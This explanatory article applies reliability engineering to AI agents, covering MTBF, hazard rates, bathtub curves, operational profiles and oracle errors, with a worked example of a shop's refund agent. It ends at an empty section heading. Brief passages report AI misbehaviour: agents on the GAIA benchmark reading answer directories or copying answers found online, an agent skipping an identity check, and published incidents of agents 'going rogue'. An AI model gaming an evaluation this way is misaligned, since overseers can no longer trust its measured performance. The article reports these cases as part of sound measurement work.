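# Mean time between failures, bathtub curves and reliability growth for AI agents

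## The basic measures of reliability and the ways an agent can age

Reliability engineering studies how often things fail, when in their lives they fail, and what their makers and owners can do about it. Its mathematics began with nineteenth-century insurers, who needed to know what to charge for insuring ships and lives, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the online statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The subject drew serious attention during the Second World War, as weapons grew more complex. Its standard tools include the mean time between failures (the average amount of operation between failures), the bathtub curve (a graph of how the failure rate changes with age), reliability growth models (which track the failure rate as engineers find and fix faults) and accelerated testing (which brings failures on early through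 heavier use or harsher conditions).

Engineers developed these methods for machines and later adapted them to software. Whether they also fit AI agents is a newer question. An agent is a language model plus software that gives it tools, memory and instructions so it can act over many steps, such as searching a database, editing a file, sending a payment, checking the result and trying again. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) review the classical methods in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* and find them usable if engineers rethink what counts as stress, repair and an amount of use.

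They also insist on assessing the whole system. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The system has failed even though no single part has broken. A reliability figure therefore applies to a specific configuration, meaning the exact combination of model version, prompt, tools, memory system and permissions.

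### Reliability as a probability

Engineers usually define reliability as the chance that a system will do its job for a given length of time in given conditions. *Effective Measurement of Reliability of Repairable USAF Systems* (Hogge, 2012) traces this definition to a 1957 report by an advisory group of the US Department of Defense. The *reliability* entry (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, gives nearly the same definition.

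A complete claim about an agent includes every part of the definition, such as "with 95% probability, this configuration will process the next 200 invoices from our suppliers without paying a wrong amount." The 95% has no meaning without the number of invoices, and without "from our suppliers" nobody knows whether the claim covers handwritten invoices in Hungarian. Engineers call the probability distribution of tasks and conditions in actual use the operational profile. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) suggests that measuring the period in cycles of use may suit AI better than calendar time, and the formulas below work for hours, tasks, steps or tool calls.

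A benchmark score summarises behaviour on selected tasks, whereas reliability concerns future service to particular users under particular conditions (Zhao 2026, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*).

Some recent work on agents defines reliability more broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, and counts consistency (repeatable behaviour under normal conditions) and predictability (well-understood ways of failing) among the dimensions of reliability. Both are worth measuring, but neither is the probability defined above, since an agent that gets every invoice wrong in the same way is consistent and quite predictable but has a reliability of zero.

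### Survival and hazard

Let $T$ be the amount of operation before a unit's first failure. The survival function, or reliability function, is the probability that the unit is still working after an amount $t$:

$$R(t) = P(T > t)$$

Its complement $F(t) = 1 - R(t)$ is the probability of failure by $t$, and the density $f(t)$ is the slope of $F$. The hazard rate is the rate of failing now, given no failure so far:

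$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{R(t)}$$

Dividing by $R(t)$ restricts attention to the survivors. Few people die at 105 because few live that long, so the density there is tiny, but those who reach 105 die at a high rate, so the hazard is large. NIST compares the hazard rate to a speedometer reading, which holds for an instant and may change the next. It can be estimated by counting failures. If 500 units enter their thirteenth month and 9 of them fail during its 720 hours, the hazard in that month is about 9/(500 × 720), or 0.000025 failures per hour.

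Survival and hazard carry the same information. Since $f$ is minus the slope of $R$, the hazard equals minus the slope of $\ln R$. Adding up the hazard from the start, where $R(0) = 1$, gives

$$R(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

In the simplest case the hazard is a constant, $\lambda$. Then $R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$, the exponential distribution, and the average time to failure is $1/\lambda$. After 1,000 hours without failure, a unit's chance of surviving any further period is the same as a new unit's. The US Department of the Army's manual *Reliability/Availability of Electrical & Mechanical Systems* (2007) gives the example of a power plant with a 95% probability of running 1,000 hours without failure. If its hazard is constant, $\lambda$ is $-\ln(0.95)/1000$, about 0.00005 per hour, and the average time to failure is about 19,500 hours. The plant has only a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$)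 of running that long without failing.

If an agent fails each task independently with probability $p$, its chance of completing $n$ tasks in a row without a failure is $R(n) = (1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. If $p$ is 2%, the chance of completing 50 tasks without a failure is 36%.

The Weibull distribution adds a second parameter, the shape $k$, so that the hazard can change with age:

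$$R(t) = e^{-(t/\theta)^k}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{k}{\theta}\left(\frac{t}{\theta}\right)^{k-1}$$

The hazard falls with age when the shape $k$ is below 1, stays constant when $k = 1$ (the exponential case), and rises when $k$ is above 1. The scale $\theta$ is the age by which 63% of units have failed, whatever the shape. NIST's example is a car fuel pump with $k = 1.5$ and $\theta$ = 8,000 hours, of which about 30% fail within 4,000 hours. With the same scale, 39% would fail by then at $k = 1$ and 51% at $k = 0.5$.

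### Mean times, repair and availability

The average of $T$ is the mean time to failure, or MTTF. It applies to things that nobody repairs, such as a light bulb, a fuse, or a single attempt at a task that ends at the first failure. The MTTF equals $1/\lambda$ when the hazard is constant, but can be misleading otherwise. The imaginary fuel pump with $k = 0.5$ has an MTTF of 16,000 hours, more than twice the 7,200 hours of NIST's pump. Yet half of the imaginary pumps fail by 4,000 hours, because a minority of very long-lived units pulls the average up.

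Mean time between failures, or MTBF, is the corresponding figure for a system that resumes operating after someone repairs or restarts it. Electropedia's 2015 entry for *mean operating time between failures* restricts the term to repairable items. The standard estimate, which the US Air Force uses, is operating time divided by the number of failures. Hogge objects that this ratio, when calculated from one stretch of a system's life, describes the system properly only if its failure rate is constant.

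Mean time to repair, MTTR, is the average time from failure back to working order. Together the two give availability, the long-run fraction of time for which the system is working:

$$A = \frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF} + \text{MTTR}}$$

An agent that runs for 50 hours between failures and takes half an hour to restore is available 99% of the time. An agent that runs for 500 hours between failures and takes five hours to restore has the same availability, but it is much more likely to finish a job that needs 100 unbroken hours.

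Availability depends on what counts as repair time. The NASA note *Availability* (Adams, 2016) distinguishes inherent availability, which counts only repair work as downtime, from operational availability, which also counts scheduled maintenance and logistical and administrative delays. The two can differ widely for agents, since a restart may take a minute but hours may pass before anyone notices it is needed. With 50 hours between failures and a one-minute restart, availability is 99.97%. If it also takes eight hours for someone to notice the failure, availability drops to 86%.

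MTBF also has more than one definition. IADC Lexicon's *Mean Time Between Failures*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces an ISO definition that measures from one failure to the next and so includes repair time. Putting that figure into the formula above counts the downtime twice in the denominator and once in the numerator, which makes the result too high. Here, MTBF counts only operating time.

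### One unit's hazard and a repaired system's failure intensity

A hazard rate describes the wait for a first failure. After a repair there will be a second failure and a third, and the natural question becomes how many failures to expect per hour at this point in the system's life. If $N(t)$ is the number of failures up to time $t$, the answer is the failure intensity, which many engineers call the rate of occurrence of failures, or ROCOF:

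$$m(t) = \frac{d}{dt}\,E[N(t)]$$

Both quantities are measured in failures per hour, and engineers have called both "the failure rate". Harold Ascher and Harry Feingold devoted much of a 1984 book on repairable systems to the resulting mistakes. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, summarises their complaint that researchers and practitioners treated times between failures as independent draws from one distribution, which could lead to badly wrong conclusions when the times had a trend.

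Suppose an operator restarts an agent after every failure, and the successive stretches of work last 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 hours. If these were the lifetimes of five separate light bulbs, their order would mean nothing. The mean is 62 hours and the standard deviation is 61. The two are equal in an exponential distribution, so an analyst would see no reason to doubt a constant hazard. If the same numbers are the history of one system, it failed three times in the first 70 hours and only twice in the next 240, so it is improving fast. Reversing the order would leave the mean, the standard deviation and the fitted distribution unchanged, but the last three failures would fall in the final 70 hours, and the system would be deteriorating fast. *Different insights for improving part and system reliability* (Ascher, 2007) makes the same point about maintenance, that identical failure numbers require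 very different remedies depending on which kind of item they came from.

The link between hazard and intensity depends on what a repair does. Lindqvist describes two extremes. A perfect repair makes the system as good as new, so $t$ in the hazard $h(t)$ restarts at zero. A minimal repair returns the system to its condition just before the failure, so $t$ continues from its value at the failure. "Virtual age" models cover the cases in between, where a repair makes the system effectively younger but not new.

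Clearing an agent's memory and restarting it from its original configuration is a perfect repair in this technical sense, because it returns the agent to its condition when new, including every fault it had then. Restarting it with its memory intact is closer to a minimal repair, and restoring last week's copy of the memory falls somewhere in between. If the hazard is constant, none of these repairs changes the failure rate, because the rate does not depend on the agent's age.

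### The bathtub curve

The failure rate of a typical product, plotted against its age, often forms a curve shaped like the side view of a bathtub. The rate starts high and drops steeply over the first weeks or months as defective units fail, which engineers call infant mortality. It then stays roughly constant for a long period, in which most products spend most of their lives, and rises again as materials wear out. In Weibull terms, the shape parameter $k$ is below 1 in the first phase, about 1 in the second and above 1 in the third. A single Weibull distribution can't produce the whole curve because its failure rate can't fall and then rise.

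There are two bathtub curves. Krohn (1969), in *Hazard Versus Renewal Rate of Electronic Items*, pointed out that engineers used the same drawing for the hazard of parts that fail once and for the failure rate of equipment that fails repeatedly. NIST says it is incorrect to speak of hazard rates for repairable systems, but it still applies the bathtub curve to them, with failure intensity on the vertical axis.

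This double use makes it easy to confuse the left side of the tub with reliability growth, because both appear on a chart as a falling line. A batch's average hazard can fall without anyone improving the units, because the weak ones tend to fail first. Suppose half the units in a batch have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half 0.01. The average hazard starts at 0.055. After 20 hours, most of the weak units have failed and the average hazard among the survivors is 0.023. The next batch from the same factory will start at 0.055 again. Reliability growth comes from changing the design, so the next batch starts at the improved level.

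In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Jones draws the bathtub curve and the growth curve on one plot and treats the infant-mortality period as the period of growth. That is a reasonable description of a prototype that engineers redesign after each failure. Jones adds that the pattern should not be expected where testers measure failures without correcting them. In 4 of the paper's 14 military and industrial data sets, the failure rate rose. Identifying why a failure rate fell requires a record of what changed between failures.

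### Why software fails without wearing out

Hardware fails largely through physical processes that take time, such as metal fatigue, corrosion of contacts and the migration of atoms through a chip, so its age matters. A program has no such processes. Any design fault is there from the first day, and the program fails whenever an input and an internal state reach it. Zhao notes that in a fixed, deterministic program these failures are entirely systematic, with the same input and state producing the same failure every time. They are described with probabilities because nobody knows all the inputs that trigger faults, or which inputs users will send next.

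The failure rate of software depends on its use as much as on its code. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that users hit every five years prevents 0.2.

This also applies to agents, with two complications. First, language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can succeed once and fail the next time, and a fault may cause a failure on a given input only some of the time. Second, an agent builds up state as it works. This can also degrade long-running conventional programs, which is called software aging, but an agent's accumulated text feeds directly into its next decision.

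### Three meanings of age

For a fuel pump, "age" means hours of use. For an agent, it can mean three things, all of which apply at once. An agent may be on the fortieth step of a run, in the third month of a deployment, and on the seventh version of the product.

Age within a run is the number of steps, tool calls or minutes since the agent began one attempt at one task. If the first failure ends the attempt, the run behaves like a light bulb, and $R(t)$, $h(t)$ and MTTF apply in their strict senses. A run that succeeds is like a bulb removed from the test while still working. If the agent can recover from an error and carry on, the errors within the run have a failure intensity and an MTBF. If an agent makes many runs in succession and begins each one afresh, every start is a perfect repair, and with a constant hazard the MTBF over the whole series equals the MTTF.

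A deployed instance is an agent that keeps its memory and role across many runs. Its age is the time or number of tasks since its deployment began. Restarting it does not necessarily reset anything. Pan and colleagues list what persists in such agents: task ledgers, permissions, credentials, and the effects of past actions on the outside world. A deployed instance is a repairable system in Ascher and Feingold's sense, and its reliability measures are failure intensity and MTBF.

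A bathtub curve could appear on either of these clocks. An assessor can look for one by tracking the hazard over the steps of many runs, or the failure intensity over the months of many deployments. Manufacturing defects usually explain the high failure rate at the start of the curve, but copies of an agent configuration do not have such defects, so that explanation does not carry over by itself.

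Reliability growth models track change across successive versions of an agent rather than over the age of one instance. Pan and colleagues class a change of software or policy as a repair action, the counterpart of an engineer's redesign. A new version is a different system rather than an older copy of the previous one, so neither a bathtub curve nor a single MTBF should cover both. In practice, the effects of age and version are easy to confuse. Suppose a provider replaces the underlying model three weeks into a deployment and failures drop by half. On a chart against the age of the instance, the drop looks just like the end of infant mortality, and an assessor who reads it that way will expect every new instance to fail more often in its first three weeks.

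The distinction is even harder to draw for agents that modify themselves. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each self-update that an agent retains as a new version, with fresh testing. A workable rule is that new entries in memory make an instance older, while a change to its model, prompt, tools, permissions or memory system makes it a new configuration. Some cases are hard to classify, such as an agent that writes a standing instruction into its own memory, which has much the same effect as editing the prompt. An assessor should decide how to classify such cases before counting failures, because afterwards it is tempting to attribute a bad week's failures to the previous version.

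## Recording failures, exposure and conditions of use

To calculate a failure rate for an agent, one must decide what counts as a failure, what amount of operation to divide by, and which conditions the figure covers. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim has no meaning unless it has a failure definition, an operating envelope (the users, inputs, tools and circumstances the claim covers) and documented evidence.

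The example here is an imaginary online shop. Its agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, and either pays a refund of up to €200, refuses, or passes the case to staff. Each request is one run, and the agent handled 10,000 in October.

### Failures and their severity

Paying the wrong amount is plainly a failure. It is less clear how to record a correct refund paid without checking the customer's identity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller volunteers a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no harm follows, but anyone who guessed a reference could get in the same way.

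Pan and colleagues would count this as a failure, because their definition covers unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes. They also count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. That rule is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, an agent may write its reasoning after the fact to justify its answer. A missing identity check is easier to detect, because it is visible in the log of tool calls.

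The shop treats a handover to a human as a success when the agent detects that it lacks support for a conclusion. Without a limit, an agent that handed over every case would be rated perfectly reliable, so the shop counts an unnecessary handover as a minor failure.

October's failures fall into four severity classes. Class 1 covers nuisances such as unnecessary handovers (160 runs), and class 2 covers broken rules that cost nobody anything (35). Class 3 covers wrong amounts and wrong refusals (28), and class 4 covers payments to the wrong person and disclosures of another customer's data (2). The failure rate is 2.25% for all classes, 0.3% for classes 3 and 4, and 0.02% for class 4 alone.

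Pan and colleagues also give a formula that combines frequency and severity in one number:

$$\text{risk} \approx P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

A severity-weighted total can hide the difference between many small failures and a few severe ones. Over 10,000 runs, 100 violations with a weight of 0.25 produce the same risk as 25 violations with a weight of 1, but a shop may be able to tolerate 100 small errors and not 25 severe ones. The total also depends on where the severity classes begin and end. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used a language model to score the severity of errors from 0 to 10. The model's instructions described a 5 as medium, but the paper's metric put everything from 1.5 to 5.5 in the low class, which has half the weight of the medium class.

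### Judging whether a run failed

In testing, an oracle is the procedure that decides whether an outcome counts as a failure. It can be a rule, a person, another language model or a mixture of these. Zhao separates the failure from the judgement about it, because an oracle can miss real failures and flag good work as failure.

Benchmarks have had both problems. τ-bench simulates customer service, including an airline desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Of its 50 airline tasks, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, had the opposite problem. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents could open a directory containing the correct answers, and in many cases they went directly to copies of the benchmark online. An oracle that compares only final answers would record those runs as successes. Human judges can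 make mistakes too, and Zhao cites research in which people overlooked some of a model's wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions.

False alarms do the most damage when failures are rare. Suppose 30 of the shop's 10,000 runs really were class 3 or 4 failures, and a language model that reads the transcripts catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the good runs. It flags 27 failures and about 100 good runs, so the apparent failure rate is 1.27%, four times the true rate. An assessor who knows the oracle's error rates can correct for them:

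$$p = \frac{q - a}{s - a}$$

$q$ is the share of all runs that the oracle flags, $s$ is the share of real failures it catches, and $a$ is the share of good runs it flags. The formula recovers the true failure rate of 0.3%. But if the assessor believes $a$ is 1.2% rather than 1%, the estimate drops below 0.1%.

Having staff recheck every flagged run is safer, because it removes the false alarms and leaves 27 confirmed failures. The three failures the model missed are much harder to find, since they are among almost 9,900 runs that it passed. For payments, the shop can check more reliably by comparing each refund with the order ledger.

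### Exposure and the aftermath of a failure

During the shop's November sale, failures of class 3 and 4 double to 60, but runs triple to 30,000, so the rate falls from 3 to 2 per 1,000 runs. Raw counts can mislead in real data too. Of four companies testing self-driving cars in California, Waymo had the most exits from autonomous mode but the fewest per mile, according to Pan and colleagues.

The unit of exposure can also distort a comparison. Suppose the agent makes 6 tool calls per run, and a new version makes 12 to do the same job with the same number of failures. The new version looks twice as reliable per tool call, although customers would notice no difference. Hours can mislead too, because a run that waits two days for a customer's photograph adds 48 hours in which the agent did nothing. The shop's customers care about requests, so the shop divides failures by runs and also logs the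 other units.

A run also needs a definite end. In Zhao's example of a customer-support service, a conversation about a billing dispute ends with an adequate answer, a handover, abandonment or a preset limit. The assessor must decide in advance how to classify unfinished conversations. Leaving out abandoned ones would make the agent look more reliable than it is, since some customers give up because it is failing them.

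The count also depends on what happens after an error. If the payment tool times out and the agent retries, the customer may receive the right amount once, which the shop does not count as a failure, or twice, which is class 3. The shop also needs a rule for what carries over to the next run. Its agent starts each run without memory, so a misunderstanding about one order cannot affect the next, whereas an agent that keeps its memory might repeat the same mistake for weeks.

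Even without memory, failures can share a cause. Suppose 12 of October's failures came from one weekend when the policy page showed an outdated rule on gift cards. Customers experienced 12 failures, but an engineer has only one problem to fix, and the 12 are weaker evidence about future months than 12 unrelated failures would be. The log should record each failure and its cause, so that an assessor can analyse the data by failure or by cause.

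### The operational profile

The operating envelope sets the boundary of a claim, and the operational profile describes how often each kind of request occurs within it. If $P(d)$ is the share of requests of kind $d$, and $p_d$ is the agent's failure rate on that kind, the overall rate is

$$p = \sum_d P(d)\,p_d$$

In October, 80% of the shop's requests were ordinary returns, with a failure rate of 0.1%. Another 15% concerned damaged goods, with a rate of 0.4%, and 5% involved gift cards or split payments, with a rate of 3.2%. The overall failure rate was 0.3%. If gift cards and split payments rise to 20% of requests in January, when people return their Christmas presents, and ordinary returns fall to 65%, the overall rate becomes 0.77%. Customers will then see failures more than twice as often, even though the agent's failure rate for each kind of request hasn't changed.

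Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's tasks resembled the easier test and 10% the harder one, the user would see a success rate of about 87%. With those proportions reversed, it would be about 59%.

The profile should also include the ways users word their requests. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A shop that tests each kind of request in only one tidy phrasing will learn little about how its agent handles customers who write in fragments or paste in a whole email chain.

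*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that the classical definition of reliability does not yet apply directly to agents, partly for this reason. An agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed distribution of demands. The paper also describes failure and operating conditions as ill-defined for agents. This is a serious objection to any single reliability figure for a general-purpose assistant. It is a much weaker objection for the refund agent, whose requests all concern one subject and leave records that the shop can count. When the frequencies are uncertain, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles. If the shop expects gift cards and split payments to make up between 5% and 20% of requests, with damaged goods steady at 15%, it can state a failure rate between 0.3% and 0.77%.

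### The configuration and a filled record

Zhao includes the model's weights, system prompt, text-generation settings, document retrieval, filters, caching and routing in the configuration. A shop that rents its model from a provider can't see all of these. Zhao cites a study that found that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved substantially differently. The shop can at least record the date and version name, and regularly rerun a fixed set of requests to catch unannounced changes. The oracle needs a version number too, because stricter judging will raise the measured failure rate even if the agent hasn't changed.

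Pan and colleagues fill in a reliability record for self-driving cars and recommend using its headings for other AI systems. Adapted to the refund agent, with some additions, it might look like this:

| Element | Entry for October |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Decide refund requests under the shop's policy; pay up to €200; hand larger or unclear cases to staff |
| Configuration | Named model version, prompt 14, four tools, no memory between runs, payment limit of €200 |
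| Operating envelope | Messages in English or German, including attempted fraud; no claim about outages at the payment provider |
| Operational profile | 80% ordinary returns, 15% damaged goods, 5% gift cards or split payments |
| Exposure | 10,000 runs (60,000 tool calls) |
| Failures by severity | Class 1: 160; class 2: 35; class 3: 28; class 4: 2 |
| Oracle | Automatic comparison with the order ledger; staff review of all flagged runs and 500 others chosen at random; rubric version 3 |
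| After a failure | Staff correct the payment; the next run starts afresh; retries belong to the same run |
| Result | 3 failures of class 3 or 4 per 1,000 runs |
| Reassess when | The model, prompt, tools, permissions or policy change, or gift cards and split payments exceed 10% of requests |

The record needs a supporting log of individual runs. Pan and colleagues want this log to link each task, configuration and amount of exposure to what the agent retrieved, which tools it used, what it changed in memory, which permissions the system checked, when humans intervened, what effects followed outside the system, and how it recovered. Much of this is impossible to reconstruct afterwards. They advise engineers to write the record before giving an agent more autonomy.

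### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate a failure rate

October's runs came from real customers, so their mix reflected actual use. Before launch, the shop has only tests, and the right tests depend on their purpose. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which provokes failures so that engineers can find and fix their causes, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often the system will fail in use. Similarly, a driving instructor makes a learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, while an examiner follows a protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving.

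Suppose the shop's engineers run 10,000 tests and, sensibly enough, concentrate on the cases they distrust:

| Kind of request | Tests | Failures | Share of real requests | Weight per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns | 1,000 | 1 | 80% | 8 |
| Damaged goods | 1,500 | 6 | 15% | 1 |
| Gift cards and split payments | 7,500 | 240 | 5% | 1/15 |

The raw failure rate is 2.47%, about eight times what customers will experience. For each kind of request, the weight in the last column is its share of real requests divided by its share of the tests. Multiplying the failures by their weights gives 8 + 6 + 16 = 30 per 10,000, or 0.3%, which is the rate for customers. Zhao mentions this technique, called importance sampling, as a way to use one set of tests for both purposes.

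However, weighting makes the estimate sensitive to individual failures. The single failure on an ordinary return now counts as much as 120 failures on gift cards, and one more like it would raise the estimate to 0.38%. The method also requires known frequencies. A tester who invents an elaborate new fraud may expose an important fault, but nobody can weight the result without some idea of how often customers will try that fraud.

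Counting the faults that testers find cannot replace estimating a failure rate, because many of those faults may rarely cause failures. Adams's study of IBM software included faults that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Faults that rare are usually found only when many copies of a program are running, since 5,000 installations would together encounter such a fault about once a year. A popular agent will therefore have more known faults than an obscure one with the same failure rate.

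Zhao places most challenging benchmarks closer to debug testing, because their designers choose difficult tasks that expose weaknesses. A benchmark can support an acceptance decision if someone shows how its tasks and scoring relate to the intended use. Without that link, the shop can't use a score of 80% on GAIA to estimate how often its agent will mishandle a refund. The rate could be far lower than 20%, because refunds are easier than GAIA's tasks, or higher, because GAIA doesn't cover the shop's policy.

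### What an average success rate leaves out

Two agents that each succeed on 80% of a shop's requests can need different handling. If one always fails on the same fifth of requests, the shop can send those to staff, but if the other fails on a different fifth each time, the shop has to check all of that agent's work.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures such differences. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

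The score for consistency of outcome on each task is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures in five runs give a score of 1, while four successes in five give 0.36. Across the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker, average scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent, which succeeded 16.7% of the time, scored 0.80, largely because it failed so consistently. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so correcting it raised the scores of agents that had not changed.

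Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and the weakest agent kept only 76% of its original accuracy. This is the more worrying result for a shop, because customers constantly rephrase their requests.

The agents were often poor at recognising their own failures. The researchers calculated how often an agent gave a success a higher confidence rating than a failure, where guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, with an 80% success rate, scored 0.54, so its confidence ratings would be almost useless for deciding which refunds to send to staff.

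Newer models improved more clearly on severity, breaking fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violations were financial errors such as incorrect charges and refunds.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It excludes severity because averaging would hide rare disasters. The score ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 across the 15 agents, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. The researchers conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability.

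That conclusion depends partly on the scale. Measured by distance from a perfect score, the best agent's shortfall is 58% smaller than the worst agent's for reliability and 76% smaller for accuracy, a much less dramatic contrast. In *New Paper*, a summary of an earlier version of the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their choice of measures is partly subjective and that slower progress is not necessarily slow. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in three years, but the researchers expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last. The tests used one software setup per benchmark, and the newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest.

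The experiments are more useful for deciding what else to record, because the score is not a probability of failure. Records could include repeated attempts at the same request, several wordings of it, and the agent's stated confidence alongside the actual result.

### Incident lists without exposure

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the latest four involved financial, medical and government data. If the agents had made 100,000 runs over the period covered, the rate would be one incident in about 5,300 runs, but if they had made a billion, it would be one in about 53 million. Readers therefore cannot tell from the list alone whether the problem is serious or extremely rare.

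The number of incidents is uncertain too. OpenAI classed two of the four new cases as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later, so a count for any recent month is probably too low. Disclosure rules also affect the total, and a rise in published cases after a rule change may reflect more reporting rather than more misbehaviour. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that six cases published in September were the first under a new reporting framework.

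Pan and colleagues use incident reports to classify the causes of failures but decline to calculate rates from the reports. In September 2026 they wrote that there was still no field repository pairing each failure with its exposure and operating context. To fill this gap, a laboratory would need to publish the number of runs or tool calls for each configuration and the rules for finding and reporting incidents.

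The time between human interventions is another possible measure, because the same logs record both the interventions and the exposure. But interventions depend on the supervisors as well as the agent. If the shop's staff read half as many transcripts, they will step in about half as often, and the average time between interventions will roughly double even if the agent has not improved.

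## Calculating mean time between failures for an agent

Suppose a company runs several copies of an agent that watches its servers and restarts services that stop responding. Over 2,000 hours of operation in total, the company records 8 failures. The estimated MTBF is the operating time $T$ divided by the number of failures $n$:

$$\text{MTBF} = \frac{T}{n} = \frac{2000}{8} = 250 \text{ hours}$$

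With only 8 failures, luck has a large influence on this figure. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, their number in a fixed amount of operation follows a Poisson distribution. With a true average of 15.76 failures per 2,000 hours, the company would see 8 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. With a true average of 3.45, it would see 8 or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing 2,000 hours by each of these averages gives an exact 95% interval of about 127 to 579 hours. A spreadsheet can find the limits from the chi-squared distribution:

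$$\frac{2T}{\chi^2_{0.975,\;2n+2}} \;\le\; \text{MTBF} \;\le\; \frac{2T}{\chi^2_{0.025,\;2n}}$$

More operating time narrows the interval slowly. With 32 failures in 8,000 hours, the estimate would still be 250 hours, and the interval would run from about 180 to 370 hours. With no failures, the data give only a lower limit for the MTBF, as the later section on evidence explains.

With a constant hazard, the chance of a clean stretch of length $t$ is $e^{-t/\text{MTBF}}$, so an agent with an MTBF of 250 hours will usually fail before it has run for 250 hours:

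| Stretch without a failure | If the MTBF is 127 hours | If it is 250 hours | If it is 579 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 83% | 91% | 96% |
| One week | 27% | 51% | 75% |
| 250 hours | 14% | 37% | 65% |

To get through 99% of days without a failure, the company would need an MTBF of about 2,400 hours, nearly ten times its estimate.

The calculation works for a continuously running agent as it does for a pump, provided the failures are independent and the hazard is constant. Twenty copies running for 100 hours each then provide the same evidence as one copy running for 2,000 hours. But if failures become more common after the first 500 hours, the twenty short runs will not show the increase. Failures that share a cause, such as an outage at the model's provider, also make the calculated interval too narrow.

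### Agents that work task by task

For an agent that handles separate requests, the natural measure is the average number of runs between failures. The online shop's refund agent had 30 serious failures in 10,000 runs in October, or one every 333 runs, with a 95% interval of about 230 to 490. The interval is too narrow, because 12 of the 30 failures came from the same outdated policy page. The agent's chance of handling the next 100 requests without a serious failure is $(1-0.003)^{100}$, or 74%.

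A figure in hours would also depend on how busy the shop is. During the November sale, the average number of runs between failures rose from 333 to 500, but the average time between failures fell from 25 hours to 12. The number of runs measures the agent's reliability, while the number of hours is more useful for deciding how many staff the shop needs to correct the agent's mistakes.

Counting runs works well when the runs are alike. But a coding agent may correct a spelling mistake in one run and rebuild a payment system in the next, so its failure rate per run is a poor estimate of how often it fails at either job.

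### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how an agent's chance of success changes with the length of the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which an agent succeeds half the time.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, hired professionals first attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful human times becomes the task's length. An agent then makes six independent runs at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve relating the agent's success to the logarithm of the task's length. The agent's 50% horizon is the task length at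 which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

Kwa and colleagues reported a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and METR later put GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later.

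The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model was near the limit of what the test could measure. The suite contained few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those were guessed rather than measured. In May 2026, METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

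METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

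### Converting a horizon into a mean life

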